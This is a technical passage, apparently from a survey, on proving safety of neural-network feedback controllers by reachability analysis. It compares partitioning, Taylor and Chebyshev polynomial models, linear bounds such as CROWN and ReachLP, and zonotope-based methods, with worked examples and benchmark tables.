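| 12 | 1 trillion | 44 hours | 2 × 10³¹ | not feasible |

The proofs over the full state space needed grids closer to the finer one. The mountain car proof used 341,523 cells, or about 580 per axis, and the HorizontalCAS proof used 74.1 million, or about 420 per axis. Grids of this kind have worked with two or three continuous variables, and four now look feasible for a small network. The time horizon is not the main obstacle, because the verifier can reuse each cell's network bounds at every step, and the proof covers unlimited time if the list of occupied cells stops changing.

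When the starting set is small, a coarser division may be enough, so four to six variables are realistic. But the successful four-variable test by Harapanahalli and colleagues covered only five steps. If a verifier divides the set only at the start and the cells keep growing, the number of cells required rises exponentially with the horizon. The verifier therefore has to divide the set again at intermediate steps, as Akinwande and colleagues do.

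Each split also tends to remove less uncertainty when there are more variables. *BernBRS* (2026), a method for finding the inputs that lead to given network outputs, compares splitting an input with splitting the range of a neuron. If a neuron depends about equally on d inputs, each input contributes roughly 1/d of the neuron's uncertainty, so halving one input removes little of that uncertainty when d is large. Splitting inputs therefore tends to work better than splitting neurons in low dimensions and worse in high dimensions.

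Experiments on larger robots gave similar results. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) ran immrax's interval method on a quadrotor and found that the bounds were still very loose after they divided the starting set into 64 cells. Sixty-four cells are enough to halve the ranges of only six of a quadrotor's twelve variables.

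Their own tool keeps the link between state and command and uses partitioning to tighten the result. In one test, using eight cells reduced the volume of the computed set from 91.94 to 27.56 and increased the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The benefit was smaller for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. For the horizontal position of the arm's tip, the computed range was 75% wider than the range in 100,000 simulations, and using 512 cells reduced the excess only to 53%.

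Splitting a few well-chosen variables can still help. For the quadrotor, Shen and Chou divided only the three angles that describe its orientation, using eight cells in total. Over long horizons, this reduced the share of runs with infinite bounds from 42% to 24%.

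## How do polynomial models of the controller keep the input-output mapping?

Partitioning reduces dependency loss by making the sets of states small. Another approach keeps the sets whole, replaces the network with a simple formula that gives the command as a function of the state, and bounds the formula's error.

The one-variable cart, x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, shows how rough the formula can be. Suppose an engineer knows only that the command at state x lies within e of −0.5x. Substituting this into the plant equation puts the next state within e of 0.5x. If the current states lie within r of zero, the next ones lie within

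r′ = 0.5r + e.

Repeating the step brings r towards 2e, where the halving and the added error balance. With e = 0.1, a half-width of 1 shrinks to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in the first three steps and approaches 0.2. If the analysis uses the exact output range instead of the polynomial model, the half-width grows to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 in the same three steps.

Even a very inaccurate formula can work better than the exact output range, because the interval of commands it allows moves with the state. With e = 0.9, the half-width rises from 1 towards 1.8 but never reaches the unsafe states, which begin at 2, so the proof covers unlimited time. The formula's interval is 1.8 wide at each state, while the exact range on [−1, 1] is 1 wide. But at x = 1 the formula's interval runs from −1.4 to 0.4, so the most harmful command it allows is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the range.

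For a plant x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t and a command u_t within e of kx_t, the half-width r of the computed state range becomes |a + bk|r + |b|e after each step. If the loop's true factor |a + bk| is below 1, the half-width settles at |b|e/(1 − |a + bk|). At a factor of 0.9, for example, it settles at 10|b|e, so loops that settle slowly need a formula kx that approximates the controller more accurately.

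### Taylor models and flowpipes

A Taylor model is a polynomial p plus an interval I, valid on a given domain. It encloses a function f if f(x) − p(x) lies in I for every x in the domain. The cart's formula, −0.5x + [−e, e], is a Taylor model of degree one.

To add two Taylor models, a verifier adds the polynomials and adds the intervals. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials, drops terms above a chosen degree, and widens the interval to cover the dropped terms and the products that involve the old intervals.

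A polynomial model preserves the feedback by expressing the command in terms of the cart's starting position s, so like terms can combine. Suppose s is between −1 and 1 and the command is −0.5s + [−0.1, 0.1], where the interval bounds the model's error. The next position is then s − 0.5s + [−0.1, 0.1] = 0.5s + [−0.1, 0.1]. A range-based method keeps only the command's range, so it gives s + [−0.5, 0.5], where nothing can cancel.

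Most plants move continuously, so the verifier also needs flowpipes that cover the motion within a step. A Taylor model flowpipe expresses the state as a polynomial in the starting state and the time, plus an error interval. Shen and Chou describe the usual construction, Picard iteration. It inserts a guess for the motion into the plant equation, integrates, and repeats with the result. For ẋ = −x, the first three guesses are

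x₀, then x₀ − x₀τ, then x₀ − x₀τ + x₀τ²/2.

Suppose x₀ lies between −1 and 1 and the time τ runs up to 0.1. The verifier tries an error interval, say [−0.001, 0.001], adds it to the last polynomial and integrates once more. The result differs from the polynomial by at most τ³/6 + 0.001τ, which is below 0.0003. This difference lies inside the trial interval, so the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, the verifier would try a larger interval.

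Closed-loop analysis treats the controller's command as an extra variable that stays constant during the control step. Its value is the controller's Taylor model in the current state, so the plant equations use a function of the state instead of an interval that doesn't depend on it.

### The error interval behaves like a range

Taylor models keep the dependence only in their polynomial part. After one step, the cart's position is 0.5s + [−0.1, 0.1]. Substituting this into the controller's formula gives a command of −0.25s + [−0.15, 0.15], and adding the two gives 0.25s + [−0.25, 0.25]. The half-width is 0.5, whereas the formula r′ = 0.5r + e gives 0.4.

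Dependency loss again causes the difference. The first step's error appears in both the position and the command, but plain Taylor model arithmetic lets the two copies vary independently. Each step then multiplies the size of the error interval by 1.5 and adds 0.1, and the computed set touches the unsafe states at step 6.

One remedy is to start each step with a new variable that spans the whole current set. This works for a single state variable, but with several it requires drawing a box around the set, which causes the wrapping effect. Another remedy, symbolic remainders, gives each past error its own symbol. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors in the first two steps, the position is 0.5s + ε₁ after one step and 0.25s + 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ after two. The copies of ε₁ now partly cancel, and the half-width is 0.4. Dutta and colleagues used Flow*'s version of this technique for all their tests.

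### Fitting a polynomial to a ReLU network

The polynomials in their comparison with output ranges came from a procedure that Dutta and colleagues call rule generation. At each control step it does the following on the current set of states:

1. Sample states, run the network on them, and fit a polynomial p to the results by regression.
2. Replace p with a function f made of linear pieces that stays within a tolerance ε of p.
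3. Compute the smallest and largest difference between the network and f.
4. Widen this interval by ε at each end, and pass p with the widened interval to Flow*.

The regression starts with a linear fit, then fits quadratic terms to the remaining error, and stops when its maximum is small enough. It also penalises large coefficients, because bounding the error takes more computation when they are large. This step doesn't have to be rigorous, since a bad fit only widens the error interval.

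Samples alone cannot bound the error, because the network may differ more from the polynomial between samples. Finding the largest difference directly would mean solving an optimization problem that combines on/off neurons with a nonlinear polynomial. Dutta and colleagues found such problems far too large for the solvers of the time, even for tiny networks, so they introduced the linear pieces.

To build a piece, the procedure picks a point, takes the tangent to p there, and extends a box around the point until the tangent's error would exceed ε. It then removes the box and repeats these steps in the remaining region. For p = x², the tangent at c has an error of (x − c)². With ε = 0.04, each piece can extend 0.2 to either side of its point, so five pieces cover the interval from −1 to 1. With many variables, the number of boxes could become very large, so the procedure splits p into a sum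 of smaller polynomials. If p has degree two, each smaller polynomial involves at most two variables.

The third step is a mixed integer linear program like the one in Sherlock. It encodes the neurons' on/off states in the same way and adds a 0/1 variable for each linear piece, requiring exactly one of these added variables to equal 1. The program performs output range analysis on the difference between the network and f. This difference can have a narrow range even when the network's own range is wide, because f already accounts for most of the output's variation with the state.

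Across the ten benchmarks, the procedure needed at most 156 linear pieces in any control step, and the regression never took more than 2.7% of the running time. The slowest part varied by benchmark. Bounding the error took 93% of the time for the largest three-variable network, which had 500 neurons, while Flow* took 98% for the unicycle.

### The polynomial for Tora

The published polynomial for Tora has ten quadratic terms in addition to its linear part. Their coefficients are so small that together they change the command by less than 0.002 on the starting box, which is 0.1 wide in each variable.

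The linear part varies by 0.1 × (1.01 + 0.54 + 0.69 + 2.1) = 0.434 over the box, so the exact output range must be about that wide. For a fixed state, the Taylor model's error bound of 0.0178 confines the output to an interval 0.036 wide, about a twelfth of that range.

The effect is visible in the arm's rotation speed, which starts at a value x₄ between 0.5 and 0.6 and changes at the rate u. After 0.1 seconds, the speed is x₄ + 0.1u. Substituting the polynomial for u lowers the coefficient of x₄ from 1 to 0.79, and Dutta and colleagues report an interval of [0.49, 0.60]. Using the output range alone would give about [0.48, 0.62]. The difference is small after 0.1 seconds, but each control step lasts 1 second and the analysis covers 20 steps.

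The procedure fits a new polynomial at every control step, so the error bound changes during the run. The largest bound for this benchmark was 0.068.

### Bernstein polynomials for other activation functions

Rule generation encodes the network using the linear pieces of ReLU networks. Huang and colleagues designed ReachNN for any Lipschitz continuous network, meaning one whose output changes by at most some constant L per unit of change in the input. This includes networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activation functions, or a mix of these.

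ReachNN uses Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values on a regular grid. For one variable between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)^{d−k},

where the sum runs over k = 0, …, d and C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. Take f(x) = |x − 0.5|, which a network with two ReLU neurons can compute. With d = 2, the grid values are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so B(x) = 0.5 − x + x². The largest error is 0.25, at the corner of the graph.

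Huang and colleagues bound the error in two ways. One uses a classical theorem, which gives a bound of (L/2)√(1/d) for one variable, or 0.354 in this example. This bound requires no sampling, but it is often loose, and halving it takes four times the degree.

The second method divides the domain into small boxes and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of each. Both functions change by at most L times the distance from the centre, so the error anywhere is at most the largest error at a centre plus L times the diagonal of a small box. In the example, 100 boxes give a bound of 0.255, close to the true 0.25. Unlike the samples in the regression, these yield a proof, because L limits how much the two functions can change between them.

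The drawback is the number of samples required. With four state variables, a domain 0.1 wide in each, L = 1 and a target of 0.01 for the diagonal term, the method needs 20 boxes per axis, or 160,000 in total. With L = 10, it needs 1.6 billion.

Huang and colleagues tested ReachNN on six plants with four controllers each, trying to prove that each system reaches a goal region. ReachNN proved this for 16 of the 24 systems. For one controller that mixed ReLU and tanh neurons, an analysis that used only intervals for the network's output failed after 25 control steps, while ReachNN proved the claim over a horizon of 35 steps. Sherlock's polynomial method and ReachNN both proved the claim for all six ReLU controllers, but Sherlock took 3 to 139 seconds and ReachNN took 128 to 7,842.

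The method can fail on networks with a large L. For a controller that balances a pendulum on a moving cart, the computed L was 874.5, and the error bound became too large at the tenth step. Huang and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first while penalising a large L. The second network's L was 14.7, and the enclosures became much tighter. The analysis applies to the second network, so an engineer would have to install that one.

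### Passing polynomials through the layers

Rule generation and ReachNN both treat the network as a single function and fit a polynomial to it. Later tools build the polynomial layer by layer. Taylor models handle the weighted sums in each layer easily, so these tools only have to approximate the activation functions, each of which has a single input.

*Verisig* (2018) was an early step in this direction. It uses the fact that the sigmoid satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ) to rewrite the whole network as another dynamical system, which it gives to Flow*. Verisig 2.0 instead passes Taylor models through the layers directly. It replaces each sigmoid or tanh with its Taylor expansion, so it cannot handle the corner in a ReLU, and its error intervals can grow quickly.

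*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems. For each neuron, its tool can use either a Taylor expansion or a Bernstein polynomial in one variable. The Bernstein polynomial of a ReLU never lies below the ReLU, and the gap is largest at zero. On [−1, 1], the polynomial of degree two is ((z + 1)/2)², which equals 0.25 at zero. Lowering the polynomial by half that gap gives an error interval of ±0.125, compared with ±0.25 for a straight line treated in the same way.

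A polynomial that approximates a single neuron more closely can still produce a wider error interval after the tool inserts the neuron's uncertain input. In one example with two cubic polynomials for the sigmoid, the one with the smaller approximation error produced an interval almost twice as wide. POLAR therefore computes both candidates and keeps the one with the smaller final interval. It also uses symbolic remainders between the layers, which cut the final error interval for one variable of a quadrotor with twelve state variables from 0.0018 to 0.00022 in a typical setting.

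POLAR proved all 28 claims in the comparison. The table gives running times for a few of them. ReachNN* is a faster version of ReachNN that uses a graphics processor. "Sherlock" means the rule-generation method, and a dash means the tool does not support the network.

| System | State variables | Activation | POLAR | ReachNN* | Sherlock | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tora | 4 | ReLU | 19 s | 1,130 s | 35 s | – |
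| Tora | 4 | sigmoid | 30 s | 13,350 s | – | 121 s |
| Car-following | 6 | tanh | 312 s | undecided | – | 5,045 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | sigmoid | 194 s | – | – | undecided |
| Quadrotor | 12 | sigmoid | 1,271 s | – | – | undecided |

On the quadrotor, Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours to compute three control steps, and its error interval reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth step. Verisig 2.0 also propagates Taylor models, so this failure shows that a polynomial does not help once the error interval dominates it.

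Huang and colleagues also tried NNV but could not prove any of the claims with it. They suggest this is probably because NNV was designed for linear systems, so dependency loss may not be the only cause of its failures.

### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

Goubault and Putot keep the mapping with simpler formulas. Their tool, RINO, represents every quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols, each between −1 and 1. Such formulas describe a zonotope, a kind of symmetric polytope. RINO carries the same symbols through the network and the plant, so a symbol that enters both the state and the command can cancel. When it approximates a nonlinear function, it adds a new symbol for the error, much like a symbolic remainder.

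The linear formulas lost little accuracy on these benchmarks. The final intervals from Verisig 2.0 were between 60% and 288% as wide as RINO's, and on most problems the widths were similar. The paper reports that RINO ran 39 to 501 times faster than Verisig 2.0. This ratio depends on the settings, because RINO used a time step of 0.05 and Verisig 2.0 mostly used much smaller ones. With a step of 0.01, RINO was 7 to 235 times faster. RINO's running times also include computing inner approximations.

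A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the shared symbols, so it can represent curved sets. For example, the points (α, α²) for α between −1 and 1 form an arc of a parabola, which no box or ordinary zonotope can represent exactly. Additional symbols, independent of the shared ones, represent the errors. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for plants, and *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) applies them to networks on their own and in closed loops.

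### Chebyshev polynomials

Polynomial zonotopes still need a polynomial for each nonlinear function. For smooth functions, most tools use a Taylor expansion around the centre of the current interval. Xie and Alanwar (2026) showed in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that this choice limits how wide the interval can be.

A Taylor series converges only as far as the function's nearest singularity, which may be a complex number. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^{−x}), is smooth on the real line, but its denominator is zero at x = ±iπ. If an interval centred on zero extends further than π in each direction, adding terms to the Taylor series about zero eventually makes the approximation worse. Chebyshev interpolation fits the polynomial to the whole interval instead of one point. For the sigmoid, it converges on an interval of any width, although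 wider intervals require a higher degree. The table gives the largest error for the sigmoid on [−4, 4].

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The limit is tightest where a controller switches between two behaviours. For a sigmoid σ(x/τ), which is sharper when τ is small, and an interval centred at m, the critical distance is √(m² + π²τ²). This distance is smallest at the switching point, m = 0.

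Xie and Alanwar compared Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials, keeping the rest of the analysis the same. For two oscillators with smooth nonlinear damping and no neural network, the Taylor version lost its enclosure at steps 17 and 21 of 100 and returned "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved both claims.

The gains for neural controllers were smaller. On Tora with a sigmoid controller and the competition's starting box, which is 0.02 to 0.03 wide, the two versions gave the same enclosures to eight digits. They differed only when Xie and Alanwar enlarged the box. The Taylor version could complete the ten control steps with boxes up to 76 times the original width, and the Chebyshev version with boxes up to 102 times. With a tanh controller, these maximums were 108 and 181 times. But when safety required each state variable to stay between −2 and 2, both versions could prove it for equally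 large boxes, because the true trajectories came close to the limit.

Chebyshev polynomials do not help with ReLU networks, which have corners instead of complex singularities, or with plant equations that are already polynomial. Users of the Taylor version can also split the starting set. On one of the oscillators, splitting it into two to four parts was enough to match the Chebyshev version, but took 1.4 to 3 times as many runs. The proofs by Xie and Alanwar cover only the discrete steps of a numerical simulation. Covering the continuous motion would also require bounds on the simulation's error and on the states between steps.

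### Where polynomial models fail

In some of the Chebyshev tests, the true states shrank to a point while the bounds from both versions blew up. Xie and Alanwar trace this to the box that carries the accumulated errors from step to step. Once the box was about 1 wide, it kept growing whichever polynomial they used. A better approximation of the controller only delays this failure.

Polynomials fit less well over large starting sets, which leads to the same problem. The POLAR tests on the quadrotor measure this effect over 50 control steps with degree-four polynomials.

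| Half-width of starting set | Final error interval for one variable | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000062 | 270 s |
| 0.1 | 0.00019 | 304 s |
| 0.2 | 0.00081 | 396 s |
| 0.4 | 0.037 | 1,271 s |

Making the set eight times as wide made the error interval about 600 times as wide. At the largest size, the analysis failed with polynomials of degree two or three, and also when POLAR ran without either Bernstein polynomials or symbolic remainders.

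Trajectories that move apart before they converge are difficult to analyze even if the starting set is small. If the distance between nearby trajectories doubles at each of the first five steps, an error of 0.01 from the first step grows to 0.16 by the end of the fifth. The larger set then makes the next polynomial less accurate, which adds more error. Dutta and colleagues saw this pattern in a drone model with 17 state variables, although the starting box was at most 0.01 wide. They suggest dividing the states in such cases, but note that this can take a lot of computation for a large model.

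The number of state variables also limits which polynomials are practical. A Bernstein polynomial of degree three in each of twelve variables has 4¹², or about 17 million, terms. Taylor models usually limit the total degree, which greatly reduces the number of terms. A polynomial of total degree four has up to 70 terms in four variables, 1,820 in twelve and about 1.3 million in 72. Shen and Chou therefore keep only the linear terms and, optionally, products of a state variable with time, so the model's size grows with the square of the number of state variables.

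## How do linear bounds and whole-loop graphs keep the mapping on larger systems?

A polynomial of total degree four in 200 variables has up to 70 million terms, while a linear function of the same variables has 201. For larger systems, verifiers therefore often describe the controller N with only two linear functions of the state, one below its output and one above:

C_L x + d_L ≤ N(x) ≤ C_U x + d_U

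CROWN computes linear bounds on the network's command, as functions of the state x, that hold for every x in a given box. A range-based method would then insert the limits on x into these bounds, which leaves only an interval of commands. The methods below first substitute the linear functions into the plant equation and then insert the limits.

### Substituting the bounds into the plant

The one-variable cart, x_{t+1} = x_t + N(x_t), shows what the order of these operations changes. Its network is N(x) = −0.5 max(x, 0) + 0.5 max(−x, 0), which equals −0.5x. On [−1, 1] both neurons are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be positive or negative, so CROWN has to approximate each one with straight lines. For an upper bound on N, it uses the lower line αx for the first neuron, which has a negative weight, and the upper line (1 − x)/2 for the second:

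N(x) ≤ −0.5αx + 0.25(1 − x)

Adding x to both sides gives a bound on the next position:

x + N(x) ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. On [−1, 1], the true maximum of both the command and the next position is 0.5.

| α | Largest command allowed | Largest next position allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The slope that gives the exact output range gives the worst bound on the cart. Getting the exact bound on the cart takes a different slope, which makes the output range twice as wide as it should be. A tool that tunes its slopes to the network alone may therefore pick ones that give loose bounds on the loop. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues avoid this by treating the plant and controller as one function, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), where π is the controller. They bound the next state directly, without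 computing the command's range.

### One matrix or two

The same cancellation works in systems with several state variables. Take a linear plant x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t and, for simplicity, an exactly linear controller u = Cx. The next state is (A + BC)x. Suppose the current states fill a box centred on zero, and let r be the list of its half-widths. Bounding A + BC as one matrix gives the next half-widths

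|A + BC| r,

where the bars replace every entry with its absolute value. Bounding Ax and BCx separately and adding the results gives

(|A| + |BC|) r.

As with the growth factors for one variable, the first result is never larger than the second, and it is smaller where the two matrices have entries of opposite sign.

For the cart with position p and speed v, the controller is u = −0.5p − v. In the equation for the next speed, v has a coefficient of 1 from the plant and −1 from the controller, so these cancel and leave −0.5p. If p and v both start between −1 and 1, the combined matrix keeps the next speed within 0.5 of zero. The separate matrices give a bound of 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, the same as the exact output range does.

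A trained network has different lower and upper bounds, so the verifier has to choose between them for each entry of B. If a command raises a state variable, the upper bound on that variable uses the upper bound on the command. If the command lowers the variable, it uses the lower one. Writing B⁺ for the positive entries of B and B⁻ for the negative ones, this gives

x_{t+1} ≤ (A + B⁺C_U + B⁻C_L)x_t + B⁺d_U + B⁻d_L.

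### ReachLP and the double integrator

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, built ReachLP on this substitution. It handles discrete-time linear plants with bounded noise in the sensors and the motion. The user chooses the directions in which to bound the next state. For each direction, ReachLP picks the lower or upper controller bound for each command, then uses a linear program to find the largest value over the current set. When that set is a box or a similar simple shape, a formula gives the same answer about ten times faster. The directions need not follow the axes, so the result can be a tilted polytope, which helps reduce the wrapping effect.

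ReachLP's bounds are looser than those of Reach-SDP, an earlier method that uses semidefinite programming, a slower kind of optimisation. But ReachLP is so much faster that some of the saved time can go to partitioning. Everett and colleagues report that ReachLP with partitioning reduced excess size fivefold in 150 times less computation time. They also applied the method to a system with 270 state variables.

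Jafarpour and colleagues compared ReachLP and ReachLipBnB with their own tool, ReachMM, on a double integrator over five steps. ReachLipBnB is a branch-and-bound method that bounds how fast the network's output can change. The controller is the small network from the ReachLP tests, with hidden layers of ten and five neurons. The position starts between 2.5 and 3, and the velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. Each tool ran with a fast setting and a slow one, and the table gives the area of the final set.

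| Method | Fast setting | Area | Slow setting | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachMM | 0.10 s | 0.062 | 1.76 s | 0.0099 |
| ReachLP, equal cells | 0.21 s | 0.15 | 3.15 s | 0.010 |
| ReachLP, cells guided by simulation | 0.91 s | 0.53 | 2.16 s | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.96 s | 0.54 | 3.68 s | 0.012 |

ReachMM was faster and more accurate than the others at both settings, though at the slow setting its area nearly matched that of ReachLP with equal cells. Its advantage over ReachLP probably comes from its adaptive partitioning and its implementation. Jafarpour and colleagues point out that, for a linear plant, their interaction-based method reduces to a formula that ReachLP already uses, so a better treatment of the controller does not explain the advantage.

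### Continuous motion and nonlinear plants

For a plant that moves continuously, ẋ = Ax + Bu, the interconnection-based method is less conservative than using the separate matrices above. It bounds the motion on each side of the box, where one state variable has a fixed value, so the effects of that variable on itself through the plant and through the controller add with their correct signs. The effects of the other variables still add as absolute values. The interaction-based method combines all the entries before it takes absolute values, and Jafarpour and colleagues prove that on linear plants its sets always lie inside those of the interconnection-based method. The invariance example, with plant and controller coefficients of 1 and −3, showed the difference on such an entry.

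A nonlinear plant has no fixed matrix A, so the interaction-based method uses bounds on the plant's derivatives instead. Consider

x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1x_t² + u_t, with u = −0.5x,

for x between −1 and 1.

1. The plant's derivative with respect to x is 1 + 0.2x, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. The controller contributes −0.5, so the slope of the whole loop lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. At the corner x = −1, the next state is −0.4. Every other x is larger by at most 2, so the next state lies between −0.4 and −0.4 + 1.4 = 1.
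4. At the corner x = 1, the next state is 0.6. Working downwards from there gives a next state between −0.8 and 0.6.
5. Both results are valid, so the next state lies in their overlap, [−0.4, 0.6].

This is the exact answer. The output range alone would give [−1.4, 1.6], three times as wide. Starting from a corner is convenient because the offset to any other point in the box has a known sign, and that sign determines which end of the slope interval to use.

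The derivative bounds take extra time to compute, and they widen as the set grows. If x ranged from −5 to 5, the plant's derivative would lie between 0 and 2 and the loop's slope between −0.5 and 1.5, so the method could no longer determine whether the next state rises or falls as x increases. This weakness made the interaction-based method less accurate over longer horizons in the bicycle test.

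### A platoon with 200 state variables

Jafarpour and colleagues tested how the methods scale using a platoon of vehicles moving in a plane. Each vehicle has two position coordinates and two speeds, so 50 vehicles have 200 state variables. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader. The others each follow the vehicle in front using a fixed formula based on the differences in position and speed. A smooth saturation function limits each acceleration command to 5, and small disturbances act on every vehicle. The starting box is 0.05 wide in each position coordinate, the starting speeds are known exactly, and the analysis covers 1.5 seconds.

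| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection-based | Interaction-based | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 s | 0.64 s | 9.4 s | 0.22 s |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 s | 1.4 s | 14 s | 13 s |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 s | 3.1 s | 43 s | 60 s |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 s | 9.7 s | 316 s | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 s | 46 s | 4,256 s | failed |

When the number of vehicles increased from one to 50, the running time grew about eightfold for the interconnection-based method, 73-fold for the interaction-based method and 455-fold for POLAR. JuliaReach was the fastest tool for a single vehicle, but it failed with 20 or more under every setting that Jafarpour and colleagues tried.

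The tools did not solve quite the same problem. The versions given to POLAR and JuliaReach left out the disturbances and the saturation of the commands, which should have made their task easier. But ReachMM only approximated the motion, using Euler's method with steps of 0.0125 seconds, while POLAR's flowpipes enclose it. The published comparison with POLAR and JuliaReach covers only running time, so it does not show how much accuracy the faster methods lost. Of the two ReachMM methods, the interaction-based one gave tighter sets for nine vehicles.

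The experiment mainly tests large plants, because only the leader has a network, and that network has four inputs no matter how many vehicles follow.

### Sets that store states and commands together

The region between two linear bounds includes points that are not on the network's graph, and a box around the next states loses the dependencies between state variables. Some set representations avoid both problems by storing the pairs (x, N(x)).

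A constrained zonotope, like an ordinary one, describes points as c + Gξ, where every entry of the vector ξ lies between −1 and 1. The entries must also satisfy a set of linear equations, which lets a constrained zonotope represent any bounded convex shape with flat sides. Zhang and Xu pass such a set through a ReLU network in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*. The output commands use the same entries of ξ as the input states, plus some new ones. The next state of a linear plant is Ax + BN(x), where x is the state and N(x) is the command, so the method adds the two terms' coefficients for each shared entry. Computing the sets of Ax and BN(x) separately and then adding them would lose the link between state and command, as range-based methods do.

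In the exact version, an unstable neuron splits the set in two where its input is zero. The neuron passes its input through unchanged on one part and outputs zero on the other. Each unstable neuron can double the number of parts, so ten of them could produce 1,024 parts after one control step and over a million after two.

The version that needs less computation keeps a single set. If an unstable neuron's input lies between a and b, it replaces the neuron's bent graph with the triangle between that graph and CROWN's upper line. The constrained zonotope keeps both lower sides of the triangle, whereas CROWN can use only one lower line. Each unstable neuron adds four variables and three equations, and these accumulate from step to step. A network with 300 neurons can add up to 1,200 variables per control step, or 24,000 over 20 steps, unless the verifier simplifies the set along the way. To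 check safety, the verifier solves one linear program per control step for each unsafe region.

Hybrid zonotopes add variables that can only be −1 or 1. These can record whether each neuron is on or off, so one hybrid zonotope can hold all the parts of the exact version. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses them for loops in which both the plant and the controller are recurrent ReLU networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Each unstable neuron adds four continuous variables, one two-valued variable and three equations, so the description grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons instead of exponentially. But checking whether the set touches an unsafe region now requires solving a mixed integer linear program, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

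Zhang and Xu let the user limit this computation by choosing how many neurons to treat exactly. The method ranks the unstable neurons at all time steps by the area of their triangles, which is −ab/2 for inputs from a to b. It treats the largest exactly and uses triangles for the rest. A neuron with inputs from −1 to 3 has an area of 1.5, and one with inputs from −0.1 to 3 has an area of 0.15, so the first has priority. Treating more neurons exactly can never enlarge the computed set, and treating enough of them exactly makes the set exact.

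The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. A network with four units approximates the plant, and one with eight units approximates the controller. Describing the exact set at the fifth time step required nine binary variables. The sets are exact for the network that approximates the plant, but may differ from the states the carts would reach.

Because the method stores pairs of starting and later states, it can also be used in reverse. Zhang and Xu picked a small unsafe region and computed every starting state that leads into it at the fifth time step. A list of command ranges would not be enough to find these states, because it does not record which states produce which commands.

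### One graph for the whole horizon

The tutorial by Li and colleagues computes reachable sets with the usual step-by-step procedure, but bounds the plant and controller together at each step. This keeps the link between state and command within each step. But if each step's result is a box, the analysis loses information about how the state variables depend on each other and on the starting state.

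The alternative is to unroll the loop. The verifier connects a copy of the plant and controller for each control step into one long computation graph, then works backwards from the last state to the first. For the cart with a position and a speed, where v_{t+1} = −0.5p_t, the position after four steps becomes

p₄ = p₃ + v₃ = 0.5p₂ + v₂ = 0.5v₁ = −0.25p₀.

Only then does the verifier insert the limits on p₀, so it avoids the boxes that widened the position's half-width from 0.25 to 4.75.

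With a trained network, the linear bounds add some error at every unstable neuron in every copy. Unrolling also takes more computation, because the verifier needs input limits for each neuron before it can compute that neuron's linear bounds. According to Jafarpour and colleagues, CROWN's computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Unrolling 50 steps multiplies the layers by 50 and the computation by 2,500, while bounding the steps one at a time multiplies the computation by 50. Cai, Fan and Bak unrolled the loop for an emergency braking system with an image-based controller, described by Akinwande and colleagues, and bounded it with α,β-CROWN. Cai, Fan and Bak reported results for at most three steps.

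The plant equations have to be part of the graph too. α,β-CROWN breaks them into elementary operations, such as sines and products, and bounds each one between linear functions. Suppose a speed v lies between 1 and 2, and the cosine c of a heading lies between 0.5 and 1. The speed in one direction is the product vc, and α,β-CROWN can use the bounds

0.5v + c − 0.5 ≤ vc ≤ 0.5v + 2c − 1.

A backward pass through all these bounds takes about as long as computing a gradient. If the result is too loose, the tool splits the starting box. It usually splits it along the variable with the largest product of box width and linear-bound coefficient, since that variable contributes most to the uncertainty.

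Li and colleagues also describe proofs that need no long graph. These proofs use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. For the one-variable cart, V(x) = x² works because one step changes it by (0.5x)² − x² = −0.75x². Checking a single step therefore covers unlimited time. This proof also needs the input-output mapping, because with only the output range, the cart could move from 1 to 1.5, raising V from 1 to 2.25.

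The difficulty is finding a suitable V and a region that the state cannot leave. Such a region usually has the form V(x) ≤ ρ for some number ρ, but α,β-CROWN works on boxes. Li and colleagues therefore use it to prove that, for every state in a surrounding box, either V(x) is above ρ or V falls at the next step. They allow a small tolerance because V cannot fall any further at the target.

### How CLIPPER bounds the plant

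CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, applies linear bounds and branch and bound to the unrolled loop. OvertPoly, an earlier solver from some of the same researchers, encodes the whole loop as a mixed integer linear program. That approach does not scale to large networks and requires ReLU controllers. CLIPPER encloses the plant the same way OvertPoly does but uses linear bounds for the network, so it also accepts sigmoid and tanh controllers.

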